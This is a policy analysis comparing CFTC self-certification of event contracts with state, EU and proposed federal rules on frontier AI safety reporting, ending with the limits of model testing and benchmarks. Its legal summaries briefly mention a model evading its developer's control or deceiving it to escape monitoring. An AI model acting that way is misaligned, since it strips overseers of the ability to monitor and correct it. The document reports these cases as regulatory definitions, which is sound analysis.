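In October 2026 the CFTC tried to strengthen its position with two rules. *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026) describes one, which took effect on publication and excludes licensed bookmakers from the definition of a swap. The exclusion addresses a problem created by the CFTC's own argument. If a contract on a football game is a swap because the result has economic consequences, then an ordinary bet on that game looks like a swap too. Because the public may trade swaps only on a licensed exchange, a literal reading of the law would have made every bookmaker in the country an illegal swaps dealer.

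The other rule is a proposal to write event contracts into the definition. According to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*, it covers contracts on sports, politics and culture, and is meant to affirm that states cannot regulate them. Courts no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so judges may give the rule less weight than they would have a few years ago. The litigation was still going on when the CFTC approved its final rule on public interest reviews in December.

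An exchange certifies that a contract complies with the Commodity Exchange Act. Neither that certificate nor the CFTC's decision not to object settles whether the Act overrides state law. If the states eventually win, exchanges will have spent years selling properly certified contracts that were illegal in much of the country.

The same gap could arise for AI developers, though this is an inference. A developer that attests to a federal agency under one statute may still be subject to a state's safety law or face a negligence suit, unless legislators clearly state that the attestation displaces both.

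### One filing for many contracts

An exchange that lists thousands of similar markets would rather not write a new filing for each. It can draft a template contract, such as one on whether one team will beat another, with blanks for the teams and date. It can then certify the template once and fill in the blanks as the season goes on. Combination contracts make this more tempting, because a weekend with 16 football games allows 4,480 different bets on the winners of any three.

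A shared filing makes sense for most of those bets, because the league publishes the score and the reasoning about one game applies to the next. It becomes a problem when what goes in the blanks affects how easily people can cheat.

Suppose an exchange certifies a template for contracts on the highest temperature in any city on any day, and the template lets the exchange choose the source of the reading. The exchange might use an official weather station behind an airport fence for one city, and for another a single sensor on somebody's roof, which a trader could warm by hand. It would have certified both contracts with one analysis, and staff who read the filing could not tell that the second contract exists.

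The CFTC's procedure for certifying a class of swaps would not allow this, because every swap in the class must use the same pricing source. A template avoids that requirement by presenting all the variants as one contract.

Staff raised the problem in Staff Letter 26-08 on 12 March 2026. The CFTC drew on the letter in its June proposal, writing that overly broad terms can prevent an exchange from giving a complete analysis of every version of a contract and prevent the agency from evaluating that analysis. It added that the legal requirements in the letter apply to every certified event contract, including those outside the Special Rule.

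Also in June, the CFTC introduced a filing system that accepts one set of documents for comparable contracts. A month later, the Division of Market Oversight objected in Staff Letter 26-22 to templates that rely on a single certificate. The two steps are compatible. Ten rainfall contracts, for example, can share a study of how the weather service measures rain, as long as the exchange identifies and certifies each contract. But an exchange under pressure to list quickly could easily have taken the new system as permission to keep relying on a single certificate.

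Another letter, 26-23, followed in August. Law360's *CFTC Flags Lapses In Event Contract Filings On Incentives* reported that staff had noticed more deficient filings for incentive programs, which reward customers or professional firms for trading, and had set out what exchanges must do when they certify one. These programs count as exchange rules, so staff can review them before they take effect. Deficient filings increased even here, which suggests that the lack of a review window for new contracts was only part of the problem. Exchanges were also submitting filings they had not prepared properly, and perhaps more of them than staff could send back.

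An AI developer might also be tempted to use a template. It could test one version of a model and attest that the whole family is safe, including a later version that can search the web and run laboratory software. The test results might hold for a version that differs only in price or speed, but they would provide little evidence about one with new tools. An official who saw only the shared attestation would not know which versions it covered. A law could require developers to name each version and explain why the earlier results still apply to it.

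### Contracts on what people say

In August 2026 the CFTC began to examine "mention markets", in which people bet on whether someone will say a particular word. NPR reported that customers had bet millions of dollars on what speakers from President Trump to soccer commentators would say. A customer might bet on whether a commentator would say "MVP" or "ankle" during a game.

Such contracts are easy to manipulate, because the speaker controls the outcome. An exchange could ban the speaker and the speaker's colleagues from trading, but it would struggle to identify a friend who trades on a tip.

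Kalshi removed all its sports mention markets after the inquiry started, according to one of NPR's sources. In September the CFTC publicly warned platforms about mention markets. Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports that the warning also covered bets on whether a person will attend an event or interact with someone, and that the agency told platforms to address the risk of manipulation before listing such contracts.

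So informal pressure still worked in 2026, at least for a small part of Kalshi's business. But it worked only after exchanges had certified the contracts and taken the public's money on them, even though the core principle they may have breached had been in force since 2000.

A more basic failure came to light in November. EconoTimes' *CFTC Examines Whether Kalshi Properly Notified It of Proposed Contracts* (2026) reported that the CFTC was looking into whether Kalshi had properly notified it of contracts, some of them about the weather. Wilkins's *The US Government Just Issued a Stark Warning to Kalshi* (2026) reported that the agency had told Kalshi to expect charges over dozens of products it had allegedly offered without notifying the CFTC. Kalshi called it a "procedural error" involving a handful of contracts, many of which were not live.

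If the allegation is right, these products had no valid certificate. The rest of the system depends on the filing, because staff cannot question an analysis they never received, and rivals and customers cannot read it on the exchange's website. Kalshi may well have made an honest mistake, since both a company that lists hundreds of contracts and its regulator can lose track of a few.

### The final rule of December 2026

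The CFTC approved new regulations under the Special Rule on 4 December 2026, and they take effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register. They replace the broad ban in the 2011 text. In 2024 the agency had proposed to keep and clarify that ban, but it withdrew the proposal in February 2026 under its new chairman, Michael Selig.

The rule narrows what it means for a contract to "involve" a listed activity. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) explains that a contract now does so only if its payout depends on whether an event tied to the activity occurs, how far the event extends or what happens within it. A contract on whether one country will invade another therefore involves war, but one on whether a parliament will raise the defence budget presumably does not, even if a war is the reason for the increase.

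Gaming is now also defined as an activity people do for recreation or entertainment under established rules, with measurable outcomes that depend on luck, skill or athletic ability. This definition covers football but not elections, which is where Judge Cobb had drawn the line in the Kalshi case. LexBlog's summary of the June proposal lists other subjects that would generally fall outside the Special Rule, including economic indicators, exchange rates and awards.

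To decide whether a contract that involves a listed activity is contrary to the public interest, the agency will weigh several factors together:

- how useful the contract is for hedging and for discovering prices
- whether the exchange can settle it reliably
- how easily traders could manipulate or disrupt the market
- whether insiders could exploit confidential information
- how much strain the contract puts on the exchange's own compliance staff.

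The factor on hedging and prices resembles the old economic purpose test, but usefulness is now one consideration among several rather than a requirement for every contract.

The agency expects to find against the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war. It assesses sports contracts individually. Under the June proposal, contracts that a single player could decide or that reward harm were suspect. According to LexBlog, the proposal disfavoured contracts on discrete actions within a game, on physical altercations outside combat sports and on any competition below college level. A contract on whether the next pitch will be a strike is easier to fix than one on who wins the game, because the pitcher can fix the pitch alone and still win.

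The proposal also disfavored contracts on games of pure chance such as roulette, whose prices contain no useful information. DeFi Rate's *CFTC Prediction Markets Rule Defines Gaming* noted that poker was different because skill shows over many rounds of a tournament.

Mention markets seem to fall largely outside the new review, because a president's speech is not a game and a commentator's choice of words is not part of the game on the field. If that reading is right, the CFTC must rely on the older and weaker powers it has over any certified contract to deal with the contracts that worried staff most in 2026.

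### Ten days, then ninety

EconoTimes reports a strict timetable for a review. The table applies it to a sports contract that an exchange certifies on Monday 1 March 2027 and lists the next day. It assumes that the rule is in force by then and that the CFTC opens its review at the last moment.

| Step | Deadline | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The CFTC opens a review | 10 days after listing | Friday 12 March |
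| The exchange receives the CFTC's written concerns | Day 15 of the review | Saturday 27 March |
| The exchange may reply and offer changes | Day 30 | Sunday 11 April |
| The head of market oversight may send a recommendation, if the general counsel agrees | Day 60 | Tuesday 11 May |
| The exchange may answer the recommendation | Day 70 | Friday 21 May |
| The CFTC may prohibit the contract | Day 90 | Thursday 10 June |

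The review can run longer only if the exchange asks for or agrees to more time. If the CFTC issues no order by the last day, the contract may stay on the market. The 2011 regulation had required the CFTC to decide either way.

The CFTC acknowledged in June that an exchange may refuse to suspend trading during a review, so the exchange in the example could take bets for 100 days before an order stopped it.

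The ten-day deadline is the most demanding part for officials. At the 2025 rate, exchanges would list about 44 new event contracts every ten days. Staff would have to find the ones that involve a listed activity, and the June proposal would then require the Commission itself to determine in writing that there was a basis to believe the contract might be contrary to the public interest. The agency's one attempt to review sports contracts after the Kalshi judgment would have missed the deadline, because the CFTC began its review of Crypto.com's contracts 22 days after they opened for trading.

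The CFTC also expects exchanges to explain in their filings whether a contract involves a listed activity and, if so, why it is not contrary to the public interest. It wrote that a general statement about the type of contract would not be enough and that staff would ask for more. But exchanges have no deadline for answering these requests, so the agency's ten days could run out while it waits for a reply.

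Many sports contracts also end long before a review could. The 2025 Super Bowl took place on 9 February, about two months before the review of Crypto.com's contracts was due to end. In the example above, a contract on a basketball game in mid-March would have paid out before the exchange received the CFTC's written concerns. An order in June could affect only contracts that were still open or contracts on later games.

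Whether an order can block contracts on future games depends largely on how the exchange has filed. The CFTC decided in June that it could review similar contracts together, even from several exchanges, and cover them all with one order. It also concluded that the Special Rule does not let it prohibit a class of contracts that nobody has yet certified, because that would amount to making a rule without the required public procedure. If an exchange has certified a template for a whole season, an order against the template could stop contracts on the remaining games. If it has certified each game separately, as staff want, the agency may have to start over with every new filing.

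The CFTC acknowledged that reviewing contracts individually could be burdensome when there are many filings, but thought the burden followed from the structure Congress had chosen. It hoped that exchanges would read its published decisions and stop listing similar contracts. Exchanges that expect to lose may do so, but Crypto.com's refusal in 2025 shows that others may not.

### The arguments over the rule

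WilmerHale's *10 Takeaways from the CFTC Event Contracts Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) quotes Selig's aim of delivering "regulatory clarity" through clear criteria for when a contract involves a listed activity. This is a fair response to the agency's record, since it fought the Kalshi case over two undefined words and settled the ErisX case through a draft order that nobody outside the agency could read. Now an exchange can see the factors in advance, learn the objections by day 15 and propose a safer version of its contract by day 30. For example, if officials object to a basketball contract, the exchange might drop the bets on individual players and keep those on the final score.

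The CFTC also thinks that event contracts are useful. Its proposal cites work by Federal Reserve economists on Kalshi's economic markets, whose prices may reflect the range of possible outcomes better than surveys or traditional derivatives do. The proposal also distinguishes these markets from bookmaking, where the company sets the odds. But the evidence that event contracts are useful is strongest for those on inflation or interest rates, while most of the money is in sports. A forecast of a football result is useful to few people who have not bet on it, apart from some businesses such as stadium owners and bookmakers.

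Opponents say the CFTC has misread its instructions. A letter to Caroline Pham, then acting chair, reprinted in *2026 Membership Book FINAL*, argues that Congress "clearly intended to prohibit any event contract involving gaming". The statute's wording weighs against them, since it says only that the agency "may" find such a contract contrary to the public interest. But the CFTC itself encouraged the stricter reading for years. Another document in the same volume quotes its 2011 announcement that it had "determined to prohibit contracts based upon the activities enumerated" by Congress, which gave anyone who relied on it reason to be surprised by a Super Bowl contract.

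Whatever Congress meant in 2010, the procedure can also be criticised because every deadline that can end a review favours the exchange. The CFTC loses its chance to act if it misses the tenth day, and the contract survives if the agency is divided or busy on the ninetieth. An exchange that answers a question late loses nothing. The CFTC defends its safeguards by saying that a prohibition should reflect "the considered judgment of the Commission as a body". That is a good principle for a commission of five, but when there is only one commissioner, it means that one person decides whether a review happens.

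The rule also does little to address how exchanges sell their contracts. Gayed reports that on 3 December, a day before approving the rule, the CFTC proposed separate restrictions on advertising, undisclosed payments to influencers, "risk-free" bonuses and credit card use. These are familiar problems in gambling, and the proposal came almost two years after the first certified sports contracts. An exchange certifies the contract's terms and their compliance with the law, so a regulator that studies only the certificate can miss harm from how people use the product.

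Selig has called the new framework "durable". The agency dropped its previous attempt, from 2024, after its leadership changed, and Wilkins expects Democrats to target prediction markets when they gain power in Washington in January 2027. A later Commission could weigh the same factors and reach the opposite conclusion on sports without changing the rule. But it would have to do so within ten days of a new listing, and it would have difficulty acting against contracts already past that deadline.

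## What must AI developers declare about safety today, and to whom?

An exchange must certify to the CFTC that a new contract complies with the law before anyone can trade it. California, New York and the European Union do not require developers to certify to a regulator that a frontier model is safe before release. California requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The EU expects developers to send its regulator a report on each of the most capable models before release. Members of Congress have proposed stricter rules since June 2026, but Congress has not enacted any of them.

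### California's duty to publish

California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train becomes a frontier model if the developer uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

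The law is concerned with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
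- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. The outcome of a lawsuit could depend on what that wording means rather than on the danger, much as the Kalshi case depended on the meaning of "gaming".

Under SB 53, a large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds the company uses, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased model weights. But the law does not prescribe the thresholds or the strength of the safeguards. If one company promised to withhold any model that gives novices measurable help with a pathogen, and another promised only to add filters to such a model, both would comply as long as they kept their promises.

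The company can also change the promises in its framework. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. It could therefore loosen a threshold, release a model under the new version the same week and explain the change a few weeks later. An exchange usually has to file a change to its own rules and wait ten business days before the change takes effect.

### What Californian officials receive

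A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must list basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include all this in the "system card" that many developers already publish with a model.

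The developer decides when a modified model needs a new report, because its framework sets out how it judges whether a change is substantial. This could allow the problem CFTC staff found with template filings, where one analysis covered products that differed in important ways.

Developers do not have to send the transparency report to any official. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of risk assessments, but only for models the developer uses internally. Developers send these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The state may therefore get a warning about a model before its release, but once the model is released, officials rely on the report on the developer's website, as the public does.

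SB 53 also has no counterpart to Regulation 40.2(b), which lets CFTC staff ask an exchange for evidence at any time. The developer publishes summaries and may redact trade secrets or details that would endanger security, if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full version for five years. The Attorney General would presumably have to obtain the underlying test results through an investigation or a lawsuit. Employees could also provide information, since the law protects those who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public, to the Attorney General or a federal authority.

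Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of a frontier model's weights or a loss of control over the model counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. But a model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count before anyone is hurt if it materially increases catastrophic risk and doesn't occur in a test designed to provoke it.

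SB 53's closest equivalent to an attestation is its ban on false statements. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer also may not make one about its compliance with its framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. The ban covers more than the required documents, so it could apply to a press release or an executive's interview remarks.

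### The stricter versions California dropped

An early version of California's *SB 1047* (2024) would have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' annual certification reports and publish summaries of its findings. This would have been closer to the CFTC's system, although an annual report covers a developer's conduct over a period, while an exchange certifies each product as it lists it.

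According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened experts to recommend a different approach. One draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started only in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the committee's analysis. The enacted law doesn't require audits. Developers need only describe their approach to using outside assessors and disclose how far they involved them.

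### New York's filing about the company

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 but thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law.

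The two laws now share most of their text, including the computing threshold, the $500 million revenue test, the ban on false statements and the rule that a developer may publish its report at the moment of release. New York's reporting deadline is tighter. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has.

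New York also requires a filing that California does not. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The company must submit the statement in advance, as an exchange does with its filing, but the statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people and need not mention the safety of any model. The company renews it every two years or when the information changes, not for each release.

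A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive these statements. The department also supervises the state's system for certifying cryptocurrencies, so it has some experience with companies that vet their own products.

The RAISE Act lets this office write rules and consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as having developers send it their frameworks. The office could perhaps use this power to require a signed statement about each new model. That would bring New York closer to the CFTC's system without a new statute, although developers might dispute whether the power goes that far. A reporting rule would still not let the office delay a release.

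Because the large developers pay for the office, its budget should grow more easily with its workload than the CFTC's, which depends on Congress.

### Europe's report before release

The EU's AI Act covers more models. Its rules for general-purpose AI apply to models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and the official guidelines use a threshold of 10²³ operations, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* explains. The main safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act has no revenue test.

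The developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) details how they can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, as the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter confirm (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*). A developer that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

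A signatory must prepare a safety framework before releasing a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the developer must complete the full risk management process whenever it makes a major deployment decision, such as launching a model or significantly updating one.

The developer then sends a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the report must arrive before the model goes on the market and describe how the developer identified, analysed and reduced the risks. Neither California nor New York requires developers to send the regulator a document about a particular model before the public can use it.

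The Code does not set a waiting period after the report arrives. The AI Office may read the report and raise concerns, but the developer does not need a reply before releasing the model. Under the AI Act as adopted, the Commission's enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Commission can request information, evaluate a model itself and ask a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. These powers are broader than the CFTC's power to stay a certified contract, because the Commission can act without first accusing the developer of a false statement.

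Signing the Code does not give a developer full legal protection either, because following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, according to the European Commission's text. An exchange that certifies a contract is in a similar position.

The Code's incident deadlines are shorter than California's. According to BCLP, developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

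### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that it would have required developers to publish safety reports before deploying new frontier models. Auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would have examined the developers. Your AI Reference's *Congress Unveils 269-Page Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the audits would have been every six months and covered developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

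In exchange, the draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could override three state laws on frontier developers. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, while some in the industry objected to its "aggressive auditing regime".

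The two sponsors then wrote a shorter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). They introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party, and the House referred it to two committees, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records. The bill uses California's computing threshold but divides developers into three groups by revenue and by spending on AI development.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months | Main duties, in addition to those above |
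|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Register with the Commerce Department; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessments, with a report at least every six months |

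The annual audit checks whether a large developer followed its own framework. The licensed verifier also judges whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, emphasises this difference in its account of the bill. The second check goes well beyond California's law, which a developer can satisfy by following a weak framework.

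The FRONTIER Act would also give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks, which would limit how weak a developer's promise could be. Another 180-day deadline would apply to criteria for when a modified model needs a new report. The Act's definition of an incident is wider than California's because it would include the theft of a frontier model's weights even if nobody was hurt.

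### What the auditors would see

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the annual auditor would get access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer could insist that auditors work on its premises or take no copies. The developer would publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days.

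A very large developer's verifier would have similar access. It would send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate changes to a damaging report before the Under Secretary saw it. Officials could also request the unredacted report and its supporting material, or order an extra assessment at any time.

Suppose a verifier sends a critical report on 1 March. The developer has until 15 March to tell the verifier what it will do about the recommendations. If it responds on that day, the verifier has until 22 March to say whether it considers the response adequate, and the Under Secretary must receive a full account by 31 March. These deadlines do not delay releases, so the developer could launch a new model on 10 March unless the Secretary of Commerce used the bill's emergency power against an imminent catastrophic risk.

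The verifier would also find the standard difficult to apply. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would therefore require a judgment about usefulness, which Congress stopped requiring for futures in 2000. A model that speeds up drug research could carry more risk than a mediocre chatbot and still pass. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about how much extra risk that benefit justified.

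### Where the federal bills stand

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. A few senators were still trying to act, but Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, thought the chance to do so before the November elections had essentially gone. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed part of the difficulty to President Trump's opposition to regulation.

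By early December the proposals had become stricter. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three serious bills on frontier AI:

- a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, the least prescriptive of the three
- the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy
- the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff.

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a large change from July, when the FRONTIER Act's sponsors promised a uniform national standard (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The July version would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for transparency, audits and incident reporting.

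The MONITOR Act goes furthest, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Congress abandoned prior approval for futures contracts in 2000.

Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, American developers already seek a form of official consent that Congress has not written into law. The White House's SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. American practice may therefore be stricter than state laws suggest. But informal arrangements can disappear quickly, as the CFTC's guidance on cryptocurrency futures did.

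The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that it has not passed by then will have to start again.

### Is any of this self-certification?

No regime now in force amounts to self-certification in the derivatives sense. California's law requires developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, and New York's will do the same and also require registration. The EU's system is the closest to Regulation 40.2. This comparison is inferred from the legal texts, since legislators did not model these laws on derivatives regulation.

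The main difference is who sets the standard. An exchange certifies that its contract meets requirements that Congress and the CFTC wrote. If its own analysis shows that traders could easily manipulate the contract, the exchange cannot truthfully certify it.

Under SB 53, a Californian developer mostly has to meet requirements it wrote itself. Suppose its tests show that a new model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, and that its filters stop nine out of ten dangerous requests. If its framework allows release in this case, the developer can publish an accurate summary of the results and release the model without breaking the law. A rival with a stricter framework would break the law by doing the same thing, which gives developers a reason to promise little.

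The published reports can still work as attestations, because a false statement has legal consequences. But in them the developer attests to what it did and to its test results, not to the model's safety. Both state laws leave duties under other laws in place, so a developer that follows its framework perfectly could still be sued for negligence.

In Europe, the AI Act sets a legal standard by requiring the developer to assess and reduce systemic risk. The developer also reports to the regulator on each model before release. That report describes how the developer handled the risks, whereas an exchange must formally certify in its filing that the product complies with every applicable legal requirement.

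The federal bills mostly avoid self-certification. The FRONTIER Act would add outside checks to the developer's own framework, and the MONITOR Act would require the developer to wait for government permission.

CFTC Regulation 40.2 requires more of an exchange listing a wheat futures contract than SB 53 requires of a developer releasing a frontier model, even though the CFTC's system looks lax compared with prior approval. The table compares the regimes as of 5 December 2026, using the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

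| Regime | Status | What the firm must state | Who receives it, and when | Who can see more evidence | Time to object before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFTC Regulation 40.2 | In force | That the contract complies with the law, with an explanation | The CFTC, one business day before trading; the public, on the exchange's website | The CFTC, on request | No formal objection period |
| California's SB 53 | In force | How it manages catastrophic risk, and a summary of its test results | The public, by the time of release | A state office, for summaries about internal use | None |
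| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | The same, plus the company's identity and owners | The public, by the time of release; a state office, for the company details | The same office, for summaries about internal use and anything it later requires by rule | None |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; signing the Code is voluntary | How it identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks | The AI Office, before release | The Commission, on request | No fixed period |
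| FRONTIER Act | Not enacted; since revised | How it manages catastrophic risk, and its test results | The public, by the time of release | Federal officials, who get unredacted copies of publications from all frontier developers, summaries about internal use from large ones and, on request, the verifier's material on very large ones; outside auditors | None, apart from emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act | Not enacted | Whatever the regulator needs to approve the model | A federal regulator, before release | The regulator | Release waits for approval |

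## Can a regulator check a safety claim as it checks a contract's terms?

If legislators required developers to certify frontier models as exchanges certify contracts, officials would find the developer's statement much harder to check. An exchange writes its contract, so anyone can read what the contract will pay and when. But nobody writes down a model's behaviour in advance, so the developer has to train the model and then run tests to find out what it does.

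### What Appendix C asks for

Appendix C to Part 38 of the CFTC's regulations replaced Guideline No. 1. It calls for the contract's terms, a description of the market, and evidence that the contract is hard to manipulate. What counts as evidence depends on how the contract settles.

If a contract ends in delivery, the exchange must show that sellers can expect to find enough of the commodity, and that buyers can resell it at market value through the usual channels. If it settles in cash, the exchange must show that the settlement price reflects the underlying market and is hard to manipulate. The price must also come from a series that is "reliable, acceptable, publicly available, and timely", in the words of the CFTC's summary. The agency provides tables of the terms most contracts contain and the standard for each, so the exchange and the official can work through the same items.

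Suppose a contract pays $1 if a named weather station records more than 50 millimetres of rain in April. An official can read the threshold, look up the station's past readings and ask who has access to the gauge. Two officials working separately should reach much the same answer.

Some contracts require more judgement. *Sports Contracts ‘Based On Actions Of Single Individual’ May Be Manipulation Risk* (O'Boyle, 2026) quotes advice that CFTC staff gave exchanges in March. Staff were wary of contracts that depend on one person, such as a referee. They were more comfortable with results that depend on many players over a long period, because no single person could usually change them "without material cost or substantial risk of detection". How much one person can affect a result is a matter of degree, but exchanges can use the advice to decide what to examine.

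Officials also can't see everything that goes into a settlement price. CFTC staff noted in their 2018 advisory on cryptocurrency that an exchange had to monitor the index that settled its contract, but had no direct duty to monitor trading in the underlying bitcoin. The later allegations about Gemini's auction suggest that a written formula can't produce a reliable price from unreliable data.

### Finding out what a model does

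The formula in a rainfall contract determines the payout for every possible gauge reading, whereas a test of an AI model covers only a few of the things people might ask it to do.

Suppose a developer sends a model 3,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. If real requests resembled the test requests, the developer could be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below about 1 in 1,000, since (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ falls to 0.05 when p is about 0.001. The model could still answer as many as 1,000 out of a million dangerous requests. Real requests are also likely to be harder than the test, because someone who wants a dangerous answer can keep rephrasing the question until one works.

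Other tests measure how much a model helps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps in a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. The difference in their success rates is an estimate of the model's contribution. This is better evidence than a quiz about biology, but it applies only to the novices, steps and amount of time tested.

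Even with a precise result, a regulator needs a threshold to judge it against, and developers set their own in their safety frameworks. There is no agreed figure for how much extra help to a would-be attacker is too much. The law on derivatives contracts has no exact figure for manipulation either, but exchanges and officials have decades of shared practice to draw on.

Many proposals for governing AI assume that capability evaluations are accurate. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, warned in a request for research proposals that these evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

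### Why good tests wear out

The CFTC wants settlement data to be public, and publishing a rainfall reading doesn't change how much rain fell. But publishing a test for an AI model can ruin the test, because developers may train later models on the questions, deliberately or by accident.

OpenAI declared in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 page about it. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

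A test can also become too easy. When the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version 14 months later. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the strongest models. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, has also warned that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

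These tests measure skill, and a model that does well on them is not necessarily dangerous. But a regulator that wrote such a test into a rule would face the same problem. Developers could train on the questions if the regulator published them, but if it kept them secret, the public could not check the result and developers could not easily prepare their own evidence before filing.

### Could one number do the job?

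In late 2026 the chief scientists of two leading developers discussed a measure that looks more like a settlement price. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's Pachocki (2026) proposed using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better prediction. At each step the model gives a probability p to the fragment of text that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p over all the steps, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8.

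OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February. So the measure showed a sevenfold acceleration that an official would want to know about.

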